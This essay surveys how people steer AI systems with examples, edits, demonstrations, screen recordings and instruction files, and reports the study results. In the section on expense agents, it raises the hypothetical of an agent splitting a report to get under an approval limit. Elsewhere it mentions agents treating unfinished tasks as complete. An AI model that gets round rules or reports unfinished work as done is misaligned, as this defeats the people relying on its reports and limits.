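A tool like this might give people better results while they use it, and it might also change what they do later in an ordinary chat window. Studies of these tools mostly measure results within the tool, which don't show whether people have picked up a new habit.

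### Treating edits as examples

If the support manager's AI drafts a reply to a customer, and she deletes the apology, shortens the rest and sends it, she has given an example without meaning to. The customer's email is the input, her version is the right output, and the AI's draft is the rejected output. DITTO had to generate its own rejected drafts, but here she produces them in the course of her normal work.

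Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a writing assistant that learns in this way. The user sees a draft and changes whatever she dislikes. The assistant's method, called CIPHER, then works as follows:

1. If the user has changed the draft substantially, a language model compares the two versions and describes a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief".
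2. CIPHER stores this description with a numerical summary of the document she was working on.
3. When she brings a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, up to five, and has the model merge their descriptions into one.
4. The merged description goes into the prompt for the next draft.

Gao and colleagues measured editing effort as the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. They added this up over 200 documents. Dividing their totals by 200 gives the average for each document, using the best version of each method:

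| What the assistant used | Tokens changed per summary | Tokens changed per email |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier edits | 241 | 156 |
| Earlier drafts and edits, pasted into the prompt | 193 | 155 |
| Preferences inferred by CIPHER | 165 | 42 |
| The user's true preferences | 33 | 9 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails, but the "user" was GPT-4, which edited each draft to fit a preference the researchers had written. In a small check with people, seven evaluators from the researchers' own network compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority favoured CIPHER over pasted edits in 11 of them. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 6% of the time. Three people also edited some of the output, but they followed preferences the researchers had given them, not their own.

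Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tried a simpler version with real people, who revised ten summaries for either young children or busy managers. GPT-4o saw up to five earlier drafts and revisions as examples in one group, kept a running list of inferred preferences in another, and learned nothing in the third. In a simulation, both ways of learning had beaten no learning after a single edit. With real participants, the summaries based on examples did not get significantly closer to what people wanted. Those based on the list did, but the eight people in that group mostly just cut sentences, and slow loading may have driven away more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou conclude that learning from edits brought no benefit.

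Thirty people in three groups are too few to support such a firm conclusion, and the researchers left out CIPHER's search for similar documents. The study is better evidence that simulated users make the method look too good. GPT-4o edited more thoroughly and consistently than people did, so its preferences were easier to infer. Gröner and Chiou also excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, assuming they weren't taking the task seriously. In everyday use, an unchanged draft could mean the user likes it or is in a hurry. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a theoretical study of learning from edits, leaves testing with people to future work.

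Even a careful edit may not show what someone would have written alone. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people wrote some personal texts, such as wedding vows or an apology, by themselves and produced others by editing AI drafts. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's style, but they remained closer to the AI's. Participants still felt the edited texts represented them. An edit therefore shows what a person will accept, and an assistant that learns from it may be learning partly from its own style.

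*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2025) avoids this problem by having the user write each text from scratch. But then she must do all the work that an AI draft was supposed to save.

The main weakness of learning from edits is that people often add information the AI never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 AI-drafted medical notes that clinicians could edit. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the AI's input did not support. A clinician might have added a test result that arrived later. An AI trained to reproduce such notes may learn to make up test results.

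Jeong and colleagues tested this with simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries. Models trained on the raw edits wrote summaries closer to what clinicians write, but with more unsupported statements. The researchers then split each edit into separate changes and undid those that added outside information or merely reflected one clinician's taste. Models trained on the remaining changes kept much of the improvement, and their summaries were mostly limited to the facts provided.

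The support manager could run into the same problem if she checks a payment and adds "your refund went through this morning" to a draft, because the AI might then tell other customers the same thing. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that drafts emails and plans, learns from edits to an email's format and style, such as changing "Best regards" to "Thanks", and is instructed to ignore edits to content, such as dates. This simple safeguard would keep the refund out of later emails, but it would also make the system ignore a useful correction to a policy.

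### Proposing borderline cases

Examples that come from edits depend on whatever work comes along. A system can instead make up cases and ask the user to judge them. It might show the manager "I think I may have been charged twice, but no rush!" and ask whether the message is urgent.

It is easy to see why a borderline case is worth more than an obvious one. If the system gives a probability *p* to the answer "yes", the information it can expect from her answer, in bits, is

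$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.29 when *p* is 0.95. If the system's probabilities are right, one doubtful email gives the system about as much information as three or four easy ones.

The labelling tool in the comment-filter study also looked for doubtful cases, but it could choose only from existing comments, whereas a language model can write new cases. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. It gave some people invented cases to judge and asked others either general yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoyed articles about health, or open-ended questions about their interests and views.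 Participants could add as much explanation as they liked.

GPT-4 then read the whole conversation and predicted how the person would judge a set of new cases. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. The researchers averaged the improvement in this score after each minute, so methods that produced useful information early did better. A method that raised the score by 0.2 in the first minute and then stopped would average 0.2 over five minutes. One that raised it by 0.04 a minute would end at the same level but average only 0.12.

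Other participants wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. For the article task, two more groups labelled real news articles, which the system picked either at random or to cover a range of subjects. In all, 388 people took part, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject.

Li and colleagues report that GPT-4's questions often drew out more useful information than written paragraphs or labels did. Participants found answering the questions no harder than the alternatives, and sometimes easier. The questions also raised considerations that people had not thought of. A blank box or a form cannot do this, because people cannot write an instruction or an example about something that has not occurred to them.

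These results are stronger evidence for asking questions than for using examples, since only one of the three kinds of question presented cases to judge. The other two drew out descriptions. Someone who says she likes tennis articles may want match reports or advice on her serve. A system could find out which by showing her an invented article to judge or by asking her directly.

The system also chooses its questions using predictions that may be wrong. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to a politely worded email being not urgent. Asking about one then has an expected information gain of only 0.08 bits, so the system will probably skip the polite complaint about a double charge that would have corrected it. A designer could reduce this risk by including some cases at random and letting the user add her own. Borderline cases can also be hard for the user. If she would call the same email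 urgent on Monday and not urgent on Tuesday, her answer will look more definite than it is.

### Asking to be shown

Sometimes a user knows what she wants but can't easily describe it. PUMICE handled some of these cases by having users point to a number or demonstrate a task on a phone. *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026) did something similar for movement in a 3D scene.

The user sits at a screen showing a castle, with a hand tracker on the desk. She might point at a gateway and say, "Put a door on this gate." If the system cannot determine how the door should open, it prompts her to demonstrate. She swings her hand through the air, and a ribbon on the screen traces the movement. A translucent door opens to show how the system interpreted her gesture. She can approve the door, reject it or ask for a change such as "open it wider".

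The system turns her movement into numbers before a language model interprets it. It fits a circle to the path of her palm, which gives a possible position for the hinge. Suppose the hand turns by *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *d*ₘ degrees between successive readings, with a minus sign whenever it goes back. The system calculates both the overall change in angle, *N*, and the total distance turned, *T*:

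$$N = d_1 + d_2 + \cdots + d_m, \qquad T = |d_1| + |d_2| + \cdots + |d_m|$$

If the hand turns 75 degrees and stops, *N* and *T* are both 75 degrees, and the door should open once. If the hand also swings back, *N* is zero and *T* is 150, which suggests that the door should open and close. The language model uses *N* and *T* along with the user's words and what she pointed at. Because the result is a hinge with its own range and speed, she can later say "slower" without repeating the movement.

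A demonstration can still be ambiguous. When *N* is zero and *T* is 300, she may have swung her hand through 150 degrees and back once, or through 75 degrees and back twice. Both motions give the same totals, which is one reason to show her a preview.

El Alaoui and colleagues tested three versions of the system with 12 people, most of whom rarely or never used 3D software. One version accepted only speech, another added pointing, and the full system also accepted hand movements and sizes shown by holding the hands apart. With each version, participants tried to reproduce the movement of a door, a flock of birds and a flag, with a nominal limit of three minutes per task. They saw each target as an animation, so the researchers did not suggest any words for describing it.

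| | Speech | Speech and pointing | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that participants declared complete | 17 of 36 (47%) | 25 of 36 (69%) | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| Average time per task | 151 s | 133 s | 120 s |
| Average words spoken per task | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Physical demand, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 23.3 |
| Participants who would keep this version | 1 | 2 | 9 |

The full system had a significantly higher completion rate than speech alone. The gap was largest for the door, which all 12 people completed with the full system and only three completed with speech alone. However, a task counted as complete if the participant was satisfied. The researchers also compared the results with the targets on 14 measures, such as the type of door and the speed of the birds' wings. The full system matched the targets most often, or tied for most often, on all eight measures that had a right or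 wrong answer, but no measure differed significantly after correction for the number of tests. The versions also didn't differ significantly in time or words spoken.

It is also unclear how much demonstration contributed. The difference in completion between the full system and speech with pointing was not significant, and the full system added two kinds of hand input at once. With the full system, people pointed in 81% of their turns, showed a size in 32% and demonstrated a movement in 21%. Pointing identifies an object but doesn't show how it should behave, so much of the hand input did not give examples.

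People demonstrated more often after the system asked them a question. During the same task, 42 of the 119 replies to the full system's clarifying questions (35%) included a movement, compared with 23 of the other 193 turns (12%). This fits the idea that people will give an example if asked for one. But the system sometimes started recording movement automatically after a question, which could account for part of the difference. Everyone had also practised with all the kinds of input beforehand, so the study does not show what they would have tried on their own.

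Nine of the 12 participants chose to keep the full system. But when participants ranked the versions by how well each matched what they meant, six put speech with pointing first and five put the full system first. The main drawback was that both versions with hand input were significantly more physically demanding than speech, even in tasks that lasted a few minutes.

This technique also works only for things people can trace by hand, and the manager can't trace "urgent." A chatbot could still borrow the idea. If she typed "make it friendlier," it could ask her for a message whose tone she likes. She may well have one in her sent mail, so providing it would take her a few seconds, but the castle experiment doesn't show whether she would bother.

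### Turning examples into a rule the user can correct

A user who has given a system some examples often can't see what it learned from them. If the system writes what it learned as an instruction, she can read and change it. It might write "Mark statements urgent and questions not urgent" from the manager's original four emails. She would probably notice the mistake at once, although she had overlooked the pattern when she chose the emails.

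In 2022, models were only beginning to be able to write such rules. In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2023) gave models five inputs with their outputs, told them that a friend had produced the outputs by following an instruction, and asked them for the instruction. The researchers then gave that instruction to a model without the examples and measured how well it handled 100 new cases.

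InstructGPT and people each wrote instructions for 24 simple tasks, such as making words plural or sentences more formal, from the same kind of examples. InstructGPT's instructions scored 43.6 on average, compared with 66.4 for those written by people. The original GPT-3's scored only 6.5. Models have since improved so much that these scores are mainly of historical interest.

Examples can still be ambiguous in the way Honovich and colleagues describe. If the input is "The coffee is too hot" and the output is "The, too, hot", the rule could be to list the words containing a *t* or the words with three letters. Five examples were usually enough to identify the rule in their tasks, which they had chosen because the instructions were clear and simple. A rule about when a complaint deserves a phone call might need many more.

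*Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning* (Gao and Das, 2024) tested whether a rule works as well as the examples it came from. Models were given pairs of answers, one preferred and one not, and wrote a summary of how they differed. The pairs alone often led to better answers than the summary alone, and using both was usually best.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found the same order with a more elaborate method, PROSE. It writes a text using its current description of the user's preferences, compares the result with what the user wrote, and revises the description, up to five times. It then splits the description into parts and drops any that the user's other texts do not support. This removed overly specific rules, such as "include personal details about characters", that had come from a single text.

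The researchers used four language models, with GPT-4o standing in for the user. The scores show how well the output fitted the user's true preferences, from −2 (clearly contradicts them) to 2 (clearly shows them):

| What the prompt contained | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's description | 0.14 |
| PROSE's description | 1.07 |
| The user's own texts | 1.37 |
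| PROSE's description and the user's texts | 1.49 |
| The true preferences | 1.83 |

In Gao and colleagues' study, descriptions did better than pasted edits. The two studies' results may differ because Gao and colleagues pasted in pairs of drafts and revisions, while Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used clean samples that the "user" had written from scratch for one kind of document. With GPT-4o, PROSE's description also did about as well as the texts. The texts conveyed overall form better, such as that of a tweet, while the description better conveyed subtleties of tone, such as being sharply critical. Sixteen human judges preferred using the texts and description together to using the texts alone in 69% of comparisons.

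A tool should therefore keep the examples after writing the rule. The user can check the rule, and the examples preserve details that the rule leaves out.

These experiments tested rules that nobody had corrected, so they don't show whether correction helps. Correction is also the weak point of this design, because users may make a good rule worse, accept a rule because it sounds sensible, or never read it. In the data-extraction study, fewer than half of the people opened the English description of their program.

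*Editable XAI* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. In the study, 14 people wrote and edited rules for an AI to follow. They also had a more accurate set of rules, but most preferred rules that reflected their own reasoning and knowledge. They had little confidence in setting exact numbers, such as the threshold for applying a rule, and some abandoned their rules after several rounds of editing failed to help.

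This comes close to a preference for words despite worse results, but people were choosing between their own words and someone else's, not between words and examples. Their choice could also be reasonable if they had to explain or maintain the rules afterwards. The finding suggests that a tool that writes rules should show what each correction changes. If the manager edits the rule about urgency, she should immediately see which of her labelled emails the AI would now get wrong.

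### Starting from a form with spaces for examples

The simplest design replaces the blank text box with a form. *How to Prompt?* (2022) describes an early tool, Story Centaur, that let people with no technical background define what an input and an output should look like, along with any text to put before, between or after the examples. The tool then assembled everything into a few-shot prompt. Users could have typed the same prompt themselves, but the form made it clear that the prompt should include examples.

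Google's PromptMaker offered a template language for writing prompts and a structured form for adding examples, according to *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (2023). For *PromptMaker* (2022), Jiang, Olson and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had used prompts to try out ideas for new products during a three-week project and a workshop. They included designers and programme managers, according to Google's summary of the work, *Prompt-based Prototyping with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Toh and Donsbach, 2022). Prompting let more people build prototypes, made the work faster and gave colleagues something concrete to discuss.

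Those are advantages over building a conventional machine-learning system, which takes specialist skills and a lot of data. To show what the spaces for examples added, Jiang and colleagues would have had to give some people the form and others a blank box. The comment-filter study did not make that comparison either.

The practitioners also had trouble finding data to use as examples, working out why existing prompts were written as they were, and telling whether a prompt was any good. A form helps little with these problems. It shows the manager where an example goes but not which one to choose. If she fills four spaces with the first four emails that come to mind, she may repeat the accidental pattern of statements and questions. She might even add weak examples to an instruction that worked well alone, just to fill the spaces.

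Forms could make examples easier to give by asking for them more specifically. A form might ask for one case that fits and a very similar one that does not, such as a pink circle and a pink square. It could also show the user last month's emails, so that they would only have to choose some and label them. Both changes would help with composing examples, which a plain form leaves entirely to the user.

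### Better results or a new habit

Suppose one of these tools sorts the manager's emails well, and the next day she opens an ordinary chatbot to plan a staff party. We can't tell from the tool's success whether she will now paste in an invitation she liked or type an instruction as before.

The studies of these designs provide little evidence on this question. Gao and colleagues mostly used a simulated user, who has no habits to change. Li and colleagues' participants answered questions for five minutes. El Alaoui and colleagues say their experiment leaves transfer and learning unresolved, because everyone practised with all the inputs first and did the tasks in the same order. Baumler and colleagues' participants said afterwards that they would like to edit AI drafts for personal writing in future, but that is an intention, and it concerns letting the AI write first rather than giving it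 examples.

Earlier evidence is not encouraging. The BotDesigner participants did not keep using sample dialogue even within one session, and the new Copilot users' general writing habits barely changed.

Researchers looking for a lasting change will also need a comparison group. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Some used models that adapted to them, and others used an ordinary one. Several aspects of how people related to the AI changed, mainly because of repeated use rather than personalisation. Without the group that used an ordinary model, the researchers could easily have attributed those changes to personalisation.

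The same could happen with examples. Suppose that the share of people who put an example in their chatbot prompts rises from 10% to 25% after a week with one of these tools, and from 10% to 20% after a week with an ordinary writing assistant. The effect of the tool is then

$$(25 - 10) - (20 - 10) = 5$$

percentage points, not 15. To measure it properly, researchers would have to assign people to the tools at random, then watch them do a different task in a blank chat box where nothing suggests using an example.

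The five designs may well differ in such a test. A tool that learns from edits can help someone for years without her realising that she is giving examples, so it gives her little reason to start pasting them into a chatbot. A form or a direct request shows her that she is giving an example and lets her see its effect. That seems more likely to teach her a method she can use elsewhere, but it takes more effort each time, and people may stop giving examples once the tool no longer prompts them.

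## Showing an agent how to do a task

When a chatbot misunderstands a request, the user can usually read the bad answer and reject it. An agent may make dozens of choices before the user sees anything, and the user may not be able to undo some of its actions, such as submitting a form. *Work2Skill* (2026), a study of agents that learn from screen recordings, gives the example "submit my reimbursement". That request leaves open which internal website to use, which receipts to attach and what to check before submitting.

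Suppose a request leaves *k* such choices open, and the agent gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets them all right is

$$q^k$$

With five open choices and *q* = 0.9, this is 59%. A demonstration that settles three of them raises it to 81%. An instruction that settled the same three would help just as much, but the user would have to think of them first. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent on an agent that follows recordings, notes that writing down every such choice can take as much effort as doing the task. An agent that has to guess may also guess differently each time, so a request that worked once can fail later.

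### Work that can serve as an example

People often have suitable examples already, because ordinary work produces them.

| Example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded screen session | Each click and entry, in order, and the result | Why the person chose them |
| Log of an agent's earlier run | Each action and what the agent saw afterwards | Which actions were detours |
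| Accepted code change | The code before and after, in the project's own style | What the reviewers would have rejected |
| Finished document | Layout, tone and level of detail | Where the information came from |
| Test with its expected result | The right output for one input, in a form a computer can check | What should happen with other inputs |

The recording and the log are demonstrations because they show steps. The user does not have to perform the steps herself. Tencent's team used successful runs by a stronger agent as demonstrations for a weaker one, and a user could likewise save a run that went well.

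### From a recording to a reusable procedure

Suppose the support manager files an expense report every month and records herself doing it in September. She opens the finance website, starts a report, enters a £64 train ticket and a £38 dinner, attaches a receipt to each, chooses the category "client travel" and submits the report.

The *Work2Skill* recorder saves a video of the user's screen along with their clicks and typing. The position of a click doesn't identify what the user clicked, so the recorder also saves the name and type of each button or field when the application makes them available. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, leaving out the still images, these names or the keystrokes lowered the average score by 5 to 11 points out of 100.

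A language model then divides the recording into parts, such as starting the report and adding the expenses. In *UI-Mate*, each part has a goal, a description of the actions and a sign that the part is complete, such as both expenses appearing on the website. The agent sees a checklist of all the parts but the details of only the current one, and moves on when the sign appears on the screen. When the agent got the whole recording at once, it could lose track of its progress and follow steps from later parts.

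The model must also work out which details change from month to month. The manager's recording includes a website, a month, a merchant, an amount, a currency and a category. Each could be fixed or variable, so one recording has 2⁶ = 64 possible readings. If a second recording has a different month, merchant and amount, those three must be variable, and 2³ = 8 readings remain. A capable model will guess that the month changes and the website doesn't, but it can't use common sense to work out whether all her expenses count as client travel.

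OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the documentation for a recording feature in its coding agent Codex, recommends that before recording, users name the inputs that might vary. *Work2Skill* instructs its model to replace details from the recording with general descriptions. Where the recording leaves something uncertain, the model has to add a check or state the limitation.

The result is usually a *skill*, a text file of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. The manager can read and correct the draft before anything runs.

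In October she asks the agent to use the skill and gives it the new receipts. If a button on the website has moved since September, an agent like the one in *UI-Mate* gives the current screen priority over the recording.

By this stage, the demonstration has become a written instruction. The agents in the *Work2Skill* experiments received only the text that a model had written from the recordings. A person who prefers to demonstrate a task can therefore still end up steering the agent with words, and she has a written rule that she can edit and share.

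### Where one recording leaves the agent guessing

October's expenses total £640 and include a taxi ride with no receipt and a hotel bill in euros. September's recording doesn't cover any of this.

Every expense in September had a receipt. The agent could leave out the taxi, submit it without a receipt, attach a bank statement or stop and ask, and any of these would be consistent with the recording.

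To enter the hotel bill, the agent needs to know whether to use euros or pounds and, if pounds, which day's exchange rate to apply. A recording of the manager typing a converted amount would show that the agent should use pounds, but not which day's rate, unless she looks up the rate on screen.

The approval limit is the hardest part of the task to show in a recording. September's report came to £102 and needed no approval, so the limit could be any amount above £102, or there could be no limit. A second recording, of a £640 report that did need approval, would only show that the limit is between £102 and £640. If an agent discovers the limit when the website rejects a report, it might split the report into two smaller ones, which would get the money paid but break the company's rule.

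More recordings would help, but she would have to wait for a month in which she lost a receipt. It is much quicker to add the missing rules in words:

> Use the finance website to file my expenses for the month I name. Enter each expense separately and attach its receipt. Choose the category that fits the purpose of the trip. If a receipt is missing, ask me. Enter foreign expenses in the original currency and let the website convert them. If the total is over £500, get my director's approval before submitting. Never split a report to stay under the limit.

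September's recording could have supplied the first two sentences and all the details of where to click. The manager had to supply the rest.

She could also have explained parts of the task aloud while recording. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* recommends this because a screen recording can't show why someone skips a step or how they choose between two options. If she had said "this is under five hundred, so I don't need approval", her demonstration would have included a spoken instruction.

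### How much demonstrations help

For *Work2Skill*, people recorded 350 tasks from two benchmarks: MyPCBench, which covers office work and everyday errands on a personal computer, and OSWorld-Verified, which covers desktop and web applications more generally. Each model wrote skills from the recordings and then attempted the tasks with and without them. The table gives average scores out of 100:

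| Model | Recorded MyPCBench tasks (64) | Changed versions of those tasks (64) | Recorded OSWorld tasks (286) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 → 85.3 | 73.5 → 81.8 | 74.5 → 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 → 86.2 | 83.3 → 87.2 | 79.2 → 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.4 → 44.6 | 42.9 → 51.6 | 32.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 → 34.1 | 27.8 → 36.3 | 27.5 → 33.4 |

The middle column is the most informative, because in the other two the model had a recording of the exact task it was attempting. A changed task might ask for a flight with a different destination, date and seat type. With the original skills, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each fully completed six more of the 64 changed tasks.

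A good recording can fail to help an agent if it is poorly converted into written guidance. The researchers tried two other conversion methods on the same recordings, and one lowered all four models' scores on the OSWorld tasks.

Tencent's team tested its own agent on 33 office tasks that each involved several applications. With one demonstration, the share of runs the agent completed in full rose from 17% to 35%, and its average progress rose from 68% to 81%. Each demonstration was a successful run of the same task by a stronger agent.

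The team also chose 30 OSWorld tasks that its agent had failed but a stronger agent could do. Demonstrations raised the average score on these from 40% to 66%, but lowered the score on four of them, perhaps because the agent followed steps that did not match what was on the screen. On ten very long tasks, mostly building computer games, human recordings and online tutorials raised the average from 77% to 81%. The team has recorded people doing 45 related but different tasks to test whether procedures carry over from one task to another, but has so far run only a small pilot.

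Experts' recordings also helped in *Instruction Agent* (2025). An agent given step-by-step text made from the recordings completed 12 of 20 OSWorld tasks that leading agents had all failed. The researchers deliberately chose tasks those agents had failed, which exaggerates the contrast.

In all these experiments, agents received information that the original request lacked. None of the experiments compared the recordings with instructions that the same people spent as long writing, so they don't show that demonstrating a task works better than describing it. In earlier evidence, demonstrations helped agents with vague requests but not with precise ones, which suggests that a good description might work as well.

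Words taken from a demonstration may not be enough, though. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) matched tutorial videos to 211 OSWorld tasks. An agent did better when given the steps together with what was on the screen, but not when given only a transcript. Perhaps narrators leave out what viewers can see.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers mostly steer coding agents with text. They keep standing instructions with their code in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a figure of more than 60,000 public GitHub projects with such a file.

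The files in their study averaged 641 words, and the longest had about 2,000. They typically contain an overview of the project, commands for building and testing it, and style rules. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of similar files for the code editor Cursor, describes them as guidelines and constraints that the agent would otherwise lack in each new session.

It is less clear how often the files include examples, and searching for the word "example" would mislead. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) quotes the rule "Write concise, technical TypeScript code with accurate examples," which asks the agent for examples but doesn't contain one.

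Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. The developers' files improved success rates by 2.4% on average, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21), and raised the cost of running the agents by as much as 19%. Files written by language models made no significant difference to success and raised costs by 20% or more.

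The agents paid attention to the files. They ran more tests and read more of the code. They also used a Python tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never when no file did, though projects that mention uv are also more likely to need it. But the overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result with Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code succeeded in 53% of attempts without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex succeeded in 59% without one and 57% with one. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

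So developers have adopted written instructions without good evidence that they help agents solve problems. Most developers have never compared their agent's work with and without an instruction file, so their choice doesn't yet show that they prefer instructions over better results. The studies also scored agents by whether the code passed tests. If a file tells an agent to follow the team's naming style and the agent complies, the developers get what they wanted but the score stays the same. Neither study compared the files with examples, such as a few earlier changes that the team had accepted.

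### Products that record a task

OpenAI released Record & Replay on 18 June 2026, according to the developer blog post *Record and Replay* (2026). The feature runs on Macs, and was initially unavailable in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The post suggests recording how to file an expense or book a parking space, and recommends the feature for tasks that are easier to show than to describe.

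In July 2026, Android Authority reported that Anthropic was introducing a similar feature, "Record a skill", for paying subscribers. It works in Claude's Mac app and records for up to about ten minutes. Anthropic's browser extension can also record workflows, but only in the older version of the side panel, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*.

Google's *How to use Project Mariner* describes a "Demo a task" option in the company's browser agent. Google shut the agent down in May 2026 and moved many of its features into other products, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026). Microsoft, by contrast, told users to start by "simply describing the task" when it opened computer use to the public in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents.

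The companies' help pages don't give usage figures, which would help explain why people favour words. Recording an example takes little extra effort, since the recordings in *Work2Skill* averaged two minutes or less and a manager who records herself filing expenses has to file them anyway. If people who have a record button still mostly type instructions, the effort of making an example can't be the whole reason.

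The help pages tend to use words rather than examples. Anthropic recommends putting example inputs and outputs in a skill, but its sample skill, for a company's visual style, lists colours, fonts and logo rules without showing a finished document. That is reasonable, since exact colours are better stated than shown, but someone who uses the sample as a template will probably write rules too.

### Words, examples and checks

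The expense case suggests using words to set limits and cover situations that haven't been demonstrated, examples to show how to do the work and exercise judgement, and checks to decide whether to accept the result. The evidence is stronger for some of these suggestions than for others.

A written warning did change how one agent worked. The instruction file for one of Khatri's three projects included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and took almost a quarter less time. The evidence is weak because it comes from five tasks, Khatri noticed the effect only afterwards, and Codex was no faster with the file. But a recording of a programmer running two short tests would not have shown that the full set was slow.

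An agent can still misread or overlook a limit written in words. Griffiths (2026) explains in *Build once, run on any agent* that teams can review and reuse skill files, while the system that runs the agent still controls its tools and permissions. If the manager's agent must never submit a report over £500 by itself, her company should write that rule and also withhold the permission to submit one.

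Some tools already combine recordings with words to handle situations that a recording does not cover. *ALLOY* (2025) turns a user's demonstration of a web task into a workflow that she can adapt with written instructions. Researchers could test whether the added words help by giving agents a recording of an ordinary month, giving half of the agents a sentence about missing receipts as well, and then removing a receipt.

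There is better evidence that examples help convey how to do a task. In one of Tencent's game-building tasks, the agent had to choose which bullet a character fires. Without a demonstration, it picked the right bullet but attached it to a single copy of the character instead of the template for all copies. The two operations look nearly the same on screen, and the agent treated the task as complete. Given a demonstration that opened the template first, the agent changed the right object.

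Judgement is harder to convey, because a recording shows what someone decided but not why. An instruction file may not convey it either. In one of Khatri's tasks, the right solution renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri attributes such near misses to a lack of programming skill rather than missing facts. Showing the agent an earlier accepted change that handled a similar problem well might have helped, though Khatri did not try this.

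Checks matter because an agent can treat a task as finished when it isn't. In a restaurant-booking task from *Work2Skill*, GPT-5.5 had to reserve a table for ten, look into three fallback restaurants and save two favourites. With guidance from either of the other conversion methods, it made the booking but skipped much of the rest, and scored 55 out of 100. It scored 100 with the *Work2Skill* version, which included instructions to deal with the fallbacks before confirming and to check both the reservation and the favourites at the end. *ReUseIt* (2025) also builds checks into reusable web workflows to make them more reliable.

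However, a check can be wrong. Tencent's team had software write tests for its training tasks, and a later audit found that about 18% of the tests that had passed a first filter did not match the task instructions. Many were too strict, and some checked the wrong thing. The manager could also check the wrong thing if she looked only at whether the website lists her report as submitted, since it would say so even if the agent had entered the hotel bill in the wrong currency.

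### Accidental steps, private data and old recordings

A recording also captures mistakes and interruptions. If the manager opens the wrong menu, goes back and then answers a message from a colleague, the agent may treat all three actions as part of filing expenses. Tencent's team had people remove such detours from its demonstrations, and OpenAI advises users to stop recording before they start any unrelated tidying up. A wrong click is fairly easy to spot in a draft skill, but it is harder to spot a habit that happened to suit September, such as choosing "client travel" because all of that month's trips were to see clients.

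Privacy may be another good reason to describe a task instead of showing it. A written instruction contains only what its author chose to write, but if the manager records herself filing an expense report, the recording may also capture her home address, part of a bank statement or a colleague's name in a notification. Anthropic warns users not to display passwords, sensitive information or private conversations while recording. It doesn't keep the video or sound, but it keeps a set of screenshots until the user deletes the task. OpenAI recommends realistic inputs without sensitive data, which is difficult when the input is a hotel bill. If the manager records the task, she could use an invented expense, discard the report before submitting it, and describe the submission step in words.

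Recordings also go out of date. If the finance website changes its layout, a procedure that relies on exact screen positions will fail, and she will probably notice. *UI-Mate* leaves positions out of its demonstrations and describes what each target looks like, which should let the agent cope with small changes. A policy change is more dangerous because the screen may look the same. If the company lowers its approval limit from £500 to £300, the agent can keep submitting £400 reports without seeing an error. A written limit would also be out of date, but it would be easier to correct.
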